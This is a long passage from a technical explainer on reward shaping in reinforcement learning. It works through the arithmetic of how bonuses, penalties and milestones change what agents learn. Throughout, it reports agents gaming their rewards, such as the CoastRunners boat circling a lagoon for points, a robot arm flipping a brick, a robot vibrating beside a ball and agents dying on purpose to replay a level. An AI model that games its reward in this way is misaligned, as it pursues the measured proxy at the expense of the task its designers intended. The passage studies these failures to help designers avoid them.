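In the first 500,000 steps, 22.5 per cent of wide-view episodes ended in lava without shaping, 28.9 per cent with the shortest-path potential and 53.3 per cent with the straight-line potential. With the narrow view, the figures were 18.7, 43.0 and 58.2 per cent, in the same order.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar attribute the increase to the rule that final states have zero potential, which gives a step into lava a larger immediate reward than the best step towards the goal.

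This rule applies to both potentials, so it does not explain why the straight-line version caused more deaths. A likely reason is that the straight-line version led agents up to the lava, while the shortest-path version led them to the opening.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the potential by 0.118 in squares next to lava. This did not help, and the death rate was 56.3 per cent. An agent loses 0.118 when it enters such a square but gets it back when it leaves, even by stepping into the lava.

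Shaping can speed up learning but also increase deaths. On the lava task with the narrow view, the shortest-path potential raised the average success rate from 0.44 to 0.79 but more than doubled early deaths. A designer training a physical robot might reject this potential for that reason.

### The unexplained failures

The three failed shortest-path runs looked at first like a result of the small reward for standing still that a negative potential creates. Khabibullaev and Dandekar isolate this reward by splitting the shaping term into two parts:

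F = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The first part depends on progress, and the second is the reward for standing still. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stays at the starting distance for all 324 steps collects 3.24 from the second part, while an agent that succeeds in 20 steps collects about 0.1.

Adding 1 to the potential turned this reward into a penalty. In the eight runs that learned with the shift, timed-out episodes lost 0.61 to 0.85 in shaping reward, while successful ones lost only 0.10 to 0.16. Two other runs failed despite the shift, so the cause of the failures remains unknown.

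The shift also reduced the total reward for reaching the goal. One step from the goal, on a path of 12 squares, the shifted potential is about 0.92, and the agent loses all of it on arrival. A quick success earns about 0.95 in task reward, so the last step yields only about 0.03. After 500,000 steps, five of the ten shifted runs were still succeeding in less than 5 per cent of training episodes, compared with three of the unshifted ones.

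### Shifts, scale and small steps

Shifting the potential matters because an agent compares new experience with its starting estimates. Wiewiora proved that a potential has the same effect as a set of starting Q-values, and Müller and Kudenko (2025) used this result to work out a suitable shift. If every Q-value starts at Q₀, the first update raises the estimate for an action only if its shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. Ideally, the shaped reward exceeds this threshold for every step towards the goal and for no other step.

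If an ordinary step has a task reward of r, the designer can achieve this by changing every non-terminal reward by

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

The potential must then change by b/(γ − 1) in every non-terminal state.

Q-learning's starting estimates made a large difference in a test on a 25-by-25 grid that used the best possible potential, the true optimal value of each state. Q-learning learned quickly when its estimates started at 0 or 0.01, but did not converge within 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or 1.

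A suitable shift also helped DQN. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill and loses 1 point per step. The formula gives a shift of about 1 when an untrained network's estimates are near zero, and this shift produced the best policies. The agent solved the task reliably only with this shift or with no shift. In Cart Pole, where the agent earns 1 point for every step it keeps a pole upright, zero and negative shifts sped up learning, while positive shifts kept performance close to zero.

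The risk again comes at the end of the episode. In a grid task with a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.95, the recommended shift lowers the potential by 20. The agent then earns about 20 extra wherever the episode ends, even if it has only run out of time. In some of Müller and Kudenko's runs, the agent learned very quickly with this shift, but in others it kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out.

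Scaling up the potential is not a substitute for shifting it. If estimates start at zero and the only reward is 1 at the goal, Müller and Kudenko's conditions require every potential to lie between 0 and 1. If the state next to the goal had a potential of 9, the final step would earn 1 − 9 = −8, and the agent would initially learn to avoid it.

Even a potential within these limits can mislead the agent when progress is slow. Suppose the potential rises evenly from 0 to 1 along a corridor of 300 steps, with γ = 0.99. A forward step earns a shaping reward of 0.0033 − 0.01Φ, which is positive only in the first third of the corridor. If the potential rises from −1 to 0 instead, every forward step earns a positive reward, but so does every backward step in the first two thirds.

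Müller and Kudenko recommend a potential that grows exponentially. Replacing Φ with 32^Φ makes the reward positive for every forward step in this corridor and negative for standing still or going back.

### Potentials from the agent's own estimates

A designer who has no good guess at the value of a state could use the agent's own. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, set the potential to η times the agent's current value estimate and update it throughout training. The Q-learning target becomes

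r + γ(1 + η)V(next state) − ηV(current state)

Using the agent's own value estimates as the potential requires no knowledge of the task, but it also gives the agent no new information. If all the estimates start at zero, the potential stays at zero in every state until the agent finds its first reward.

Adamczyk and colleagues proved that the method converges when η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 at γ = 0.99. In tests on 40 Atari games, the best overall setting of η was about 2, roughly 400 times that upper limit.

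Small updates may be why such a large η can work. Suppose an action ends the episode with a reward of 1, and η = 2. If each update fully replaced the old estimate, the estimates would run 0, 1, −1, 3, −5 and so on. If each update moved the estimate only a tenth of the way to its target, it would settle at one third. This is the correct shaped value, because it equals the reward of 1 minus the potential of two thirds.

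The game-by-game results probably overstate the benefit. For each game, Adamczyk and colleagues compared no shaping with the best of six non-zero settings, using five runs per setting. Even if shaping had no effect, the best of six averages would be about 1.3 standard errors above the true mean. Their comparison of fixed settings across all games avoids this problem, and values near 2 still did best.

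### How large the extra reward should be

In sparse tasks, a very small bonus may have no effect, and a very large one can outweigh the task reward. Ma, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, reward each state according to the success rate of past episodes that passed through it. While data are scarce, they draw this rate at random from a wide range, which encourages exploration. When they added the bonus to soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm, its average return in a simulated pushing task rose from 0 to 167.

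In tests on six tasks, bonus weights of 0.4 to 0.8 worked best. A weight of 0.2 distinguished too weakly between good and bad states, while at 1 the randomness of the bonus overwhelmed the task reward. These numbers depend on how Ma and colleagues scale the success rate, so they do not transfer directly to other bonuses.

Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani (2020), in *Effects of Sparse Rewards of Different Magnitudes in the Speed of Learning*, found a similar peak with penalties unrelated to the agent's progress. They trained a simulated robot arm to slide a puck to a target. The arm lost 1 point at every step until the puck was in place, and they subtracted more at random steps. Subtracting 5 on half of the steps worked best, and subtracting 10 on 30 per cent of them came second. These are average penalties of 2.5 and 3 per step, and larger averages did worse.

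The penalties may have worked by widening the gap between failure and success. The algorithm relabelled about 80 per cent of its training samples as successes by treating the puck's actual position as the target, and these samples kept a reward of 0. Random bonuses of 1 had the opposite effect, and the arm stopped learning when it received them on more than half of its steps. Vargas and colleagues used only one random seed, so the exact position of the peak may be due to chance.

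### When novelty bonuses help

Novelty bonuses work best when the agent's main problem is that it explores too little. In Ma and colleagues' tests on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a widely used novelty bonus averaged about 5,494 points, while SAC, TD3 and PPO without a bonus all scored zero. But in a robot reaching task, SAC alone averaged 156.5, while two agents with different novelty bonuses scored only 69.3 and 4.6.

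*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) tested two novelty bonuses on PPO agents with six types of neural network, using ten runs per combination. In one task, the agent had to find an invisible path by trial and error, and each wrong step sent it back. A bonus for new observations made agents explore, but they had to remember the path to benefit. The bonus raised the success rate from 16 to 56 per cent with one memory network, but only from 14 to 17 per cent with another. With a network that had no memory, the rate fell from 6 per cent to zero.

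In another task, the agent watched a fixed sequence of symbols and then repeated it backwards. The bonuses made almost no difference, because the agent had nothing more to discover by exploring.

A novelty bonus can also weaken the effect of a better signal. The network that had reached 56 per cent with the novelty bonus reached 75 per cent when Malegaonkar and colleagues instead rewarded it with 0.1 for each step forward along the invisible path. Combining the two rewards lowered this to 61 per cent. A second type of novelty bonus, given only for first visits within an episode, did not cause this drop.

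Malegaonkar and colleagues found that frequent reward for the wrong thing was much worse than no extra reward. Their agents received 0.1/128 (about 0.0008) for stepping on squares of the path they already knew. An agent that collected this forever would get at most 0.16 in discounted reward, compared with 1 for finishing the path, so the best policy did not change. But the memory networks' success rates fell from 14–20 per cent to 2–7 per cent. Adding a novelty bonus restored the two best networks to their earlier level.

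A penalty of 1/128 for each wrong step stopped learning completely. The best policy again stayed the same, because an agent that has learned the path makes no wrong steps. But an agent has to make mistakes to discover the path, and all six networks learned to stay on known safe squares. Both novelty bonuses restored learning in the networks with memory, even though one of them added only 0.3 times as much reward per step as the penalty subtracted. A similar penalty did not stop learning in a task where the agent had nowhere to wait without incurring it.

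## How a shaping term changes which behaviour earns most

A shaping term can stop an agent from learning even when it leaves the best policy unchanged, as the small penalty for wrong steps on the invisible path did. It can also make some other behaviour earn more than finishing the task, and the agent then learns that behaviour well. Both failures produce an agent that rarely finishes, so they are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies.

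A shaping term has changed the optimum if it makes some other behaviour earn a higher return than doing the task. The streak bonus did this by making easy jobs earn more than valuable ones. More training will not fix this, so the designer has to change the reward. An agent may instead be stuck at a local optimum, a policy that earns more than any small variation of it but less than some very different policy. If the very different policy is the one the designer wants, the reward is sound and the agent has not found that policy.

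*Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021) illustrates a local optimum with a maze that has two goals, one worth 0.5 and one worth 1. Reaching either goal ends the episode, and the one with the smaller reward is easier to reach. An agent that finds it first may go there every time and seldom see the other. With γ = 0.99, the larger reward is still worth more after discounting if it is up to 68 moves farther away. Beyond that, the nearer goal is the better choice. A second learning program added reward along the path to the larger goal, and the agent switched to that goal.

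A designer can find out which failure has occurred by adding up the training reward for one successful attempt by a person or a hand-written program. If the agent's behaviour earns more than that attempt, the optimum has changed. If it earns less, the agent is stuck, and the designer can keep the reward and change the exploration or the starting positions.

If the agent's algorithm discounts rewards, the comparison between behaviours must use discounted totals too. Suppose an agent collects a shaping reward of 0.006 per step for 300 steps without finishing, when it could have reached a goal worth 1 in 20 steps. With γ = 0.99, it earns 0.57, against 0.93 for going to the goal, so the optimum hasn't changed and the agent is stuck in a worse behaviour. The undiscounted totals, 1.8 and about 1.1, would wrongly suggest that the shaping term had changed the optimum.

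### Loops

Suppose an agent gets 0.1 each time it completes a four-step loop, and the goal, worth 1, is 20 steps away. With γ = 0.99, repeating the loop forever is worth

0.1 × 0.99³/(1 − 0.99⁴) ≈ 2.5

Going straight to the goal is worth 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83. The loop remains the better choice as long as each round gives a reward of more than about 0.034.

A time limit changes the best policy but does not remove the problem. If episodes last 200 steps and there is no discounting, an agent that repeats the loop 50 times earns 5. It can earn 5.5 by completing 45 rounds and then walking to the goal. With this policy, it succeeds in every episode, but always at the last moment. The agent must be able to observe the time to know when to leave the loop.

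The best-known loop comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which a simulated agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

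A bicycle circling far from the goal approaches it for half of each lap and moves away for the other half. A lap with a radius of 20 metres is about 126 metres long and brings the bicycle 40 metres closer before taking it back. If the reward is proportional to the distance gained and moving away carries no penalty, circling earns about 32 per cent as much per metre as riding straight to the goal, but it can continue forever. Without discounting, an agent 1,000 metres from the goal would collect more shaping reward by circling than by riding straight there once it had circled for about 3.1 kilometres.

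Discounting complicates this explanation because the straight ride earns its reward sooner. If the reward for circling is spread evenly and any reward for arriving is ignored, then at γ = 0.99 circling is worth more only when the straight ride would take fewer than about 38 steps. With a more distant goal, the circling agent could have been stuck in a local optimum. Randløv and Alstrøm also pointed out that circles of a certain radius are physically very stable on a bicycle, which would make them easy to find for an agent that has only just learned to balance. An equal penalty for riding away would remove the net reward for circling whether or not circling was optimal, but the agent would still have to learn to steer out of the circle.

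Later accounts often put the circle in a different place. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021), for example, describes the bicycle as circling the goal. That would earn nothing for progress, because a bicycle on a circle centred on the goal never gets closer to it.

The loop that earns extra reward can be much shorter than the bicycle's. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, credit Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 paper with the story of a soccer robot that received reward for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same behaviour as switching back and forth between touching the ball and not touching it.

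If the robot touches the ball on every second step and earns b each time, vibrating forever is worth about 50b at γ = 0.99. A bonus of 0.02 per touch makes vibrating worth about 1, while a goal worth 1 that takes 20 steps to score is worth only about 0.82 after discounting. With a bonus of 0.001, vibrating is worth about 0.05, so scoring earns more. A robot that still vibrated would be stuck in the worse behaviour, and practice at scoring could help it escape. The approach bonus that stopped all twenty navigation agents from learning created another loop of this kind.

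Novelty bonuses are harder to collect in a loop because they usually shrink with familiarity, but randomness can keep them from shrinking. Some novelty bonuses depend on how badly the agent predicts what it will see next. An agent with such a bonus can stop in front of a screen that flashes random images, because the images never become predictable. Counting visits instead would not help if every new image counted as a new state. Researchers first demonstrated the problem by putting such a screen in a simulated maze. According to Forbes and colleagues, a programmer training an agent to play Pokémon later ran into a version of it by accident.

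### Delay

An agent does not need a loop if it receives a bonus at every step. Suppose each step before the end earns b, the goal is worth 1, and the agent can reach it on step N. Finishing is worth

b(1 − γᴺ⁻¹)/(1 − γ) + γᴺ⁻¹

and never finishing is worth b/(1 − γ). Never finishing is therefore better by

γᴺ⁻¹[b/(1 − γ) − 1]

which is positive whenever b is greater than 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, any bonus above 1 per cent of the goal's value makes it best never to finish, however close the goal is. The distance affects only how much the agent gains by staying away.

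The threshold falls as γ rises, from 10 per cent of the goal's value at γ = 0.9 to 0.1 per cent at γ = 0.999. A designer who raises γ so that the agent gives more weight to distant rewards may therefore turn a harmless bonus into a harmful one without changing the reward. With no discounting and a fixed time limit, any positive bonus makes it best to finish on the last possible step.

In a recent case from *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a language model wrote reward functions for a small grid world in which an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. A PPO agent trained with it walked in circles and reached the goal in only about 5 per cent of episodes.

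This bonus was too large because the agent could exceed the threshold by walking in circles. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and turning earns nothing. If it walks around the edge of a three-by-three block of squares, two thirds of its actions are forward steps, so it earns an average of about 0.013 per action. Training used γ = 0.99 and the goal is worth at most 1, so the threshold is at most 0.01 per action. Circling a two-by-two block, with a turn after every forward step, would earn an average of 0.01 and roughly break even.

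In the same grid world, success rates depended far more on the reward function than on chance during training. Their standard deviation was 47.5 percentage points between reward functions, but only 0.3 points between training runs that shared a function. Failures that recur across runs suggest a fault in the reward, but they do not prove that the optimum has changed, because a sound reward can also trap nearly every agent in the same place.

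Automatic checks have the same difficulty. The study's program warned of possible reward hacking when the average training reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20 per cent. On a related task, success averaged 71 per cent with this check and 100 per cent without it, though each average came from only three runs. The check probably lowered success by raising false alarms that prompted the language model to rewrite functions that were working, since an agent that is learning the early stages of a task also collects extra reward before it starts to succeed.

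In simulated walking, a survival bonus can leave an agent stuck standing still even though walking remains the best policy. Standard walking and hopping tasks often reward forward speed, add a bonus for each time step the robot stays upright, and subtract a penalty for effort. Suppose the survival bonus is 1 per time step, walking earns another 1, there is no effort penalty, and a fall ends the episode. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent that never falls earns a discounted return of 100 by standing still and 200 by walking.

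An untrained robot cannot walk without falling. If it has a 5 per cent chance of falling at each step, walking is worth about 34, and standing still earns three times as much. Walking earns more only when the chance of a fall drops below about 1 per cent per step. The robot has to practise walking to become that steady, but it may learn to stand still before it has practised enough.

Raising the survival bonus to 5 makes it harder for the robot to learn to walk, because walking then earns more reward than standing still only if the chance of a fall is below about 0.2 per cent. Lowering the bonus, or starting some episodes with the robot already in motion, would help it learn. If the penalty for effort is greater than the reward for speed, however, standing still is the true optimum, and more training will not lead the robot to walk.

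### Early ending

Designers often give the agent a small penalty on every step to encourage speed. The penalty also gives the agent a reason to end the episode by failing. Suppose reaching the goal takes 50 steps and earns a reward of 1, while a pit two steps away ends the episode with no reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a penalty of c per step, the return is 0.61 − 39.5c for going to the goal and −1.99c for stepping into the pit. Once c is above about 0.016, the best policy is to step into the pit.

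With a smaller penalty, a skilled agent still earns most by going to the goal, but a beginner can learn to give up. At c = 0.01, an agent that always succeeds earns about 0.22 by going to the goal and −0.02 by jumping. An agent that succeeds in one attempt out of ten, and falls into the pit after 50 steps in the other nine, expects −0.33 from trying. Trying earns more than jumping only if the agent succeeds at least 61 per cent of the time, which almost no agent does early in training.

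The designer might add a penalty for falling into the pit. With a penalty of 2, jumping is worth about −2, so it is no longer the agent's best option. But the one-in-ten agent's expected return from trying is now −1.43, while waiting forever in a safe place returns −1, so the agent earns more by waiting. Starting some episodes near the goal would be a better remedy, because the agent would succeed more often and incur the per-step penalty for fewer steps.

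Ending an episode early can also earn more reward without any penalty. Agents trained on the Atari game *Road Runner* have learned to die near the end of the first level because replaying it scores more points than going on. The incentive for this loop comes from the game's own score.

### Payment for part of the task

Milestones create another kind of trap, in which the agent satisfies the measurement of an early stage and goes no further. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. At every step, the arm received the reward for the most advanced stage it had reached:

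| State of the task | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 centimetres above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

A fuller version also increased the reward smoothly from 0 to 0.125 as the fingers approached the brick, and from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm carried the brick towards its place on the other brick.

While designing these rewards, Popov and colleagues ran into several failures. In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In another, it did not stack the brick because the reward for grasping stopped before the reward for stacking began.

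With the published values, this reluctance would be a local optimum. An arm that held the brick for the whole episode would earn at most 37.5, whereas policies that stacked reliably averaged more than 100. But an arm that often fails to stack can still earn more by holding on. Suppose 75 steps remain, and releasing the brick and settling it into place takes 10 steps without reward. Holding on earns 18.75 and a successful attempt earns 65. If a failed attempt earns nothing, trying to stack earns more on average only when the arm succeeds at least 29 per cent of the time. The values may have been different when the reluctance appeared, since Popov and colleagues were still adjusting the reward.

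Their experiments with the finished rewards support the same explanation. With only the reward for stacking, the arm learned nothing. With a reward for grasping added, it slowly learned to grasp. A further reward for reaching the brick made this much faster, but the arm still didn't learn to stack, even though stacking earned four times as much per step as grasping. It learned to stack only with the fuller version, which used smooth rewards. Holding the brick right above its place earned up to 0.5 per step, so the fuller version gave more reward for not finishing than the simpler one did. It worked anyway, presumably because it brought the arm to a position from which stacking was easy to discover.

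Popov and colleagues also got agents out of the trap without changing the reward. When they started some episodes with the brick already in the gripper, some agents learned the whole task from the simple reward for grasping and stacking, but the reward for stacking alone still failed. When they instead started episodes at random points along an earlier agent's successful attempts, every run learned to stack reliably within a million steps, even with the reward for stacking alone. If the reward had favoured holding the brick, changing the starting position could not have fixed the problem.

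In a third failure, the arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that the program mistakenly based the reward for grasping on the height of the brick's bottom face, which the arm could raise by turning the brick upside down without picking it up.

By flipping the brick, the agent could easily earn the milestone reward without learning the skill it was meant to teach. If stacking still earned a reward of 1 per step, stacking remained the best policy overall, and the agent was stuck with a worse one. Better exploration would be an awkward remedy, because the reward kept drawing the arm towards a useless movement. The obvious fix is to measure the grasp correctly. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the final goal needs the same care, so the agent should earn the stacking reward only when the brick is the right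 way up and its bottom face meets the top of the other brick. If a flipped brick had also passed the test for stacking, the best policy itself would have changed.

### The boat that did not finish the race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes perhaps the most famous example of an agent that pursued extra reward at the expense of its task, although OpenAI had not added any reward. The agent was trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, with the game's score as its reward. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course and get none directly for progress around it. OpenAI assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race.

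The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored about 20 per cent higher on average than human players.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. According to OpenAI, the points were the game's own score, so the training reward contained no shaping term for the researchers to remove. The score was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they wanted.

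The comparison with human players shows that the agent had found a behaviour that earned more than normal racing, rather than getting stuck in a local optimum that earned less. Better exploration might have found a loop that earned even more, but it would not have made the boat return to racing.

Potential-based shaping would not have solved the problem either. If circling in the lagoon is better than racing under the game's score, it stays better after the designer adds a potential. OpenAI suggested having the agent learn from human demonstrations or from people's ratings of its behaviour. A reward for finishing the race would express the goal directly, but it would be sparse, and the designer would again need some way to help the agent reach the finish for the first time.

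## Limiting, learning and withdrawing extra reward

The simplest way to keep extra reward from outweighing the task is to limit how much of it an agent can collect. A designer can also take the extra reward back after a success, phase it out during training, or adjust its size according to its effect on the task reward.

### Limits on the total

If the extra reward is never negative and adds up to at most C per episode, the policy with the highest training reward earns at most C less in task reward than the best policy for the task. The extra reward can't make up for a larger shortfall.

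A cap on the total extra reward provides this guarantee directly. In the earlier example, an agent could earn 0.1 each time it repeated a four-step loop instead of walking 20 steps to the goal. With a cap of 0.5, the best policy repeats the loop five times and then walks to the goal, so its task return is 0.68 instead of 0.83. A lower cap would waste fewer steps, but the agent gets no more guidance in an episode once it reaches the cap.

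Giving the bonus for each milestone only once also limits the total extra reward. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, each reward function has a small memory that resets at the start of an episode, so it can record that the agent has already received the bonus for picking up a key. But if the key is useless and lies five steps off the path to the goal, a single bonus of 0.1 still makes the ten-step detour slightly more valuable than going straight there.

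For progress towards a goal, the designer can reward only a new closest distance. Liang, Ardalan and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, use this rule to train a four-legged robot to walk to a series of goals:

reward = λ × max(closest distance so far − current distance, 0)

Under the closest-distance rule with λ = 1, if the robot's distance from the goal goes from 10 metres to 7, 9, 7 and then 6, it earns 3, 0, 0 and 1. A plain approach bonus would also give it 2 for returning from 9 metres to 7. The closest-distance rule limits the total to λ times the starting distance, and a bicycle riding in circles would earn nothing after its first lap.

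The rule doesn't help with detours. A robot in a dead end 5 metres from the goal may have to back out to 12 metres before it finds a way through, and it gets no further reward from the rule until it is closer than 5 metres. Unlike a potential based on straight-line distance, though, the rule doesn't penalise the retreat. Liang and colleagues also penalise the robot for staying near places it has already visited. Without their goal-conditioned rewards, the success rate on courses of five goals fell from 79.2 to 70.7 per cent, but they did not test the closest-distance rule separately.

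Like a streak bonus, all three limits make the reward depend on history, so the agent should be able to observe what it has already collected or how close it has been.

### Taking the bonus back after a success

ELLA, a method by Mirchandani and colleagues, trains agents to follow instructions such as "put the red ball next to the blue box" in a grid world. An agent receives a bonus λ for each relevant simpler instruction it completes, such as "go to the red ball", but at most once per episode for each one. If the agent completes the whole task, ELLA subtracts all the bonuses, adjusted for discounting, from the final reward.

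For example, suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1 earns bonuses on steps 2 and 4 and completes the task on step 5, for a task reward of 1. The deduction is

0.1/0.9³ + 0.1/0.9 = 0.248

so the final reward is 0.752. The agent's return is then

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9³ × 0.1 + 0.9⁴ × 0.752 = 0.656

which is 0.9⁴, exactly what it would have earned without bonuses. If the agent earns the same two bonuses but fails the task, it keeps them, and its return is 0.163 instead of zero.

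This is the main difference from a fully repaid bonus, such as the potential-based streak bonus. Mirchandani and colleagues leave failed episodes alone because a deduction there would reduce every failure's return to zero, which could remove much of the benefit to learning. To stop failure from becoming attractive, they keep the bonus small:

λ < γᴴr/n

Here H is the maximum episode length, r is the reward for succeeding on the last possible step, and n is the number of simpler instructions. Even an agent that completes all the simpler instructions then earns less by failing than by succeeding on the last possible step.

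This limit can be very strict. One of their tasks had 36 simpler instructions and allowed 128 steps. A success on the last step earned 2 points, compared with nearly 20 for a very quick one. With γ = 0.99, λ would have to be below about 0.015. If the designer knows that an optimal attempt never takes more than 20 steps, the limit on λ rises to about 0.39.

The rule also compares single episodes, so it doesn't fully protect the best policy when success depends on chance. Suppose one route succeeds 50 per cent of the time and earns no bonuses when it fails, while another succeeds 45 per cent of the time and always earns both bonuses. With the numbers above, the first route averages 0.33 and the second 0.38, so the agent would choose the less reliable route. λ = 0.1 is within the limit if there are two simpler instructions and at most ten steps.

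In tests with PPO, ELLA sped up learning most when the full task was much harder than its parts. It gave no gain on a set of tasks that were little harder than going to an object, and only a small gain on a set with more than 1.5 million possible instructions. It also required 15,000 positive and negative pairs of examples for each simpler instruction, to train the program that recognises when the agent has completed that instruction.

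### Phasing out the bonus

A designer can instead anneal the extra reward, multiplying it by a weight that falls to zero during training. Once the weight reaches zero, the agent trains on the task reward alone, so the optimal policy is the correct one for the task. However, the agent may not reach that policy from the one it has already learned.

An agent may keep a habit after the bonus that encouraged it is withdrawn. If it has learned to circle and never reaches the goal, it is left with a sparse reward, and its returns of zero provide no signal for changing its behaviour. The agent often explores less by this stage too, because many training programs reduce random actions over time.

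Withdrawing the bonus may also make the agent lose a useful skill. Suppose it picks up a key in 90 per cent of episodes but reaches the goal in only one episode in a thousand. Without the bonus, about 90 per cent of batches of 100 episodes contain no reward at all, so little reinforces picking up the key. Withdrawing the bonus suddenly can even discourage the skill. If the critic's estimates still include a bonus of 0.2 for the key, picking it up produces an estimated advantage of about −0.2 until the critic adjusts. Lowering the bonus's weight slowly makes these errors smaller, and waiting until the agent reaches the goal often gives the task reward time to start reinforcing the skill.

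*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) tested gradually withdrawing a novelty bonus on 61 Atari games. Gradual withdrawal did better overall than a constant bonus. Its average score was lower on the games where the bonus was most useful (384 against 427 on a normalised scale), but the uncertainty was far too large to establish a difference. These scores do not show whether agents kept habits or lost skills as the bonus was withdrawn. No fixed schedule suits every task, since agents in *Carnival* benefited from more exploration near the end of training. Bahrpeyma lists the relationship between the speed of such changes and the stability of learning as unresolved.

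### Putting task performance first

Chen and colleagues' own method automatically adjusts the balance between task reward and novelty bonus. In principle, the agent maximises their sum, subject to the condition that its task return equals the best possible. Since nobody knows the best possible return in advance, the program trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it for comparison.

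The main policy's training reward is

(1 + α) × task reward + novelty bonus

and the program updates α by

α ← α − c × (J_mixed − J_task)

where J_mixed is the main policy's task return, J_task is the second policy's, and c is a small step size. For example, if α is 1, c is 0.01 and the returns are 80 and 100, α rises to 1.2 and the task reward gains weight. If the main policy does better than the second one, α falls and the novelty bonus matters more.

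If the program could enforce the condition exactly, the bonus would only break ties between policies that were optimal for the task. In practice, the bonus can help because the comparison policy is still learning too. Before either policy finds any task reward, both have a task return of zero, so the agent can explore without violating the condition.

On the Atari games, a run with this method had an estimated 65 per cent chance of outscoring a run trained on the game score alone, compared with 49 per cent for a run with a novelty bonus of constant weight. It also had an estimated 59 per cent chance of outscoring a run with a gradually withdrawn bonus. Results were less consistent with a different novelty bonus.

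The method requires two policies. The program estimates each policy's return partly from the other's experience, which works only while the two behave similarly. If both settle on the same mediocre behaviour, comparing them cannot reveal the problem.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the method could also balance other shaping terms, but they did not test this. With a streak bonus of β = 0.1, an agent that always chooses the easy job from the earlier example has a lower task return than one that always chooses the hard job, so the program would raise α. Always choosing the hard job becomes the better of the two policies once α exceeds about 5.9.

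### Learning the weight from its effect on the task

A designer can also let the program learn how much to trust the extra reward in each situation. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, give the agent the reward

r + z(s, a) f(s, a)

where r is the task reward, f is the designer's shaping term and z is a learned weight for each state and action. Training has two levels. The inner level improves the policy on the combined reward, and the outer level changes the weights to improve the task return.

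Let θ stand for the policy's parameters and φ for the parameters that determine the weights. In outline, each round has three steps:

1. Update the policy on the combined reward, which changes θ to θ′.
2. Estimate how θ′ would have differed if φ had been slightly different.
3. Change φ in the direction that would have made θ′ earn more task reward.

By the chain rule, the direction in the third step is

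(effect of φ on θ′) × (effect of θ′ on task return)

In a simple case, the designer gives an extra reward of 1 for action A, but only action B earns task reward. A larger weight z makes the updated policy choose A more often, which lowers the task return, so the outer update reduces z. If z becomes negative, the misleading bonus becomes a penalty for A and helps the agent learn B. Hu and colleagues report that their method turned harmful shaping terms into useful ones in some tests on simulated control tasks.

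This method does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same, and it requires more computation than ordinary training. It also depends on the task reward that the shaping term was meant to supplement. While every episode has a task return of zero, changing the weights has no measurable effect, so the outer level cannot learn. When the task reward is very sparse, the designer's initial weights therefore have to lead the agent to its first success. Devidze describes a related method in which the agent designs its own reward online but also receives exploration bonuses, which can provide a signal before the first success.

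*Reward Training Wheels* (2025) introduces a method in which a second learning program, the teacher, sets the weights of several extra rewards according to the agent's recent performance. In tests on driving through confined spaces and over rough ground, agents with the teacher succeeded more often and needed less training than agents with fixed weights chosen by experts.

### Reward functions written by language models

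Language models can also write and revise shaping terms. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward function in code from a description of the task. Two faults were common. Some functions gave the agent too much reward at every step, like the bonus for forward steps that made an agent walk in circles. Others misused the environment's interface, for instance by confusing the numbers that stand for actions. A rarer fault was a bonus too small to have any effect.

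To refine a function, the program trained a PPO agent with it for 500 episodes. It then sent the language model the old code, the success rate, the average training reward and any warnings about likely faults. The model could revise the function up to three times before a final training run of 3,000 episodes. The table shows the average percentage success rates over ten runs.

| Task | No extra reward | First attempt | After refinement | Human-written |
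|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal (8×8 grid) | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| Key, door and box | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| Gap in lava | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| Four rooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

Refinement helped most on the first two tasks, but agents did best without any extra reward on the last two. Longer training does not explain the gains, because agents without extra reward reached only 4.7 per cent on the first task when they trained for 4,500 episodes, the most that refinement used.

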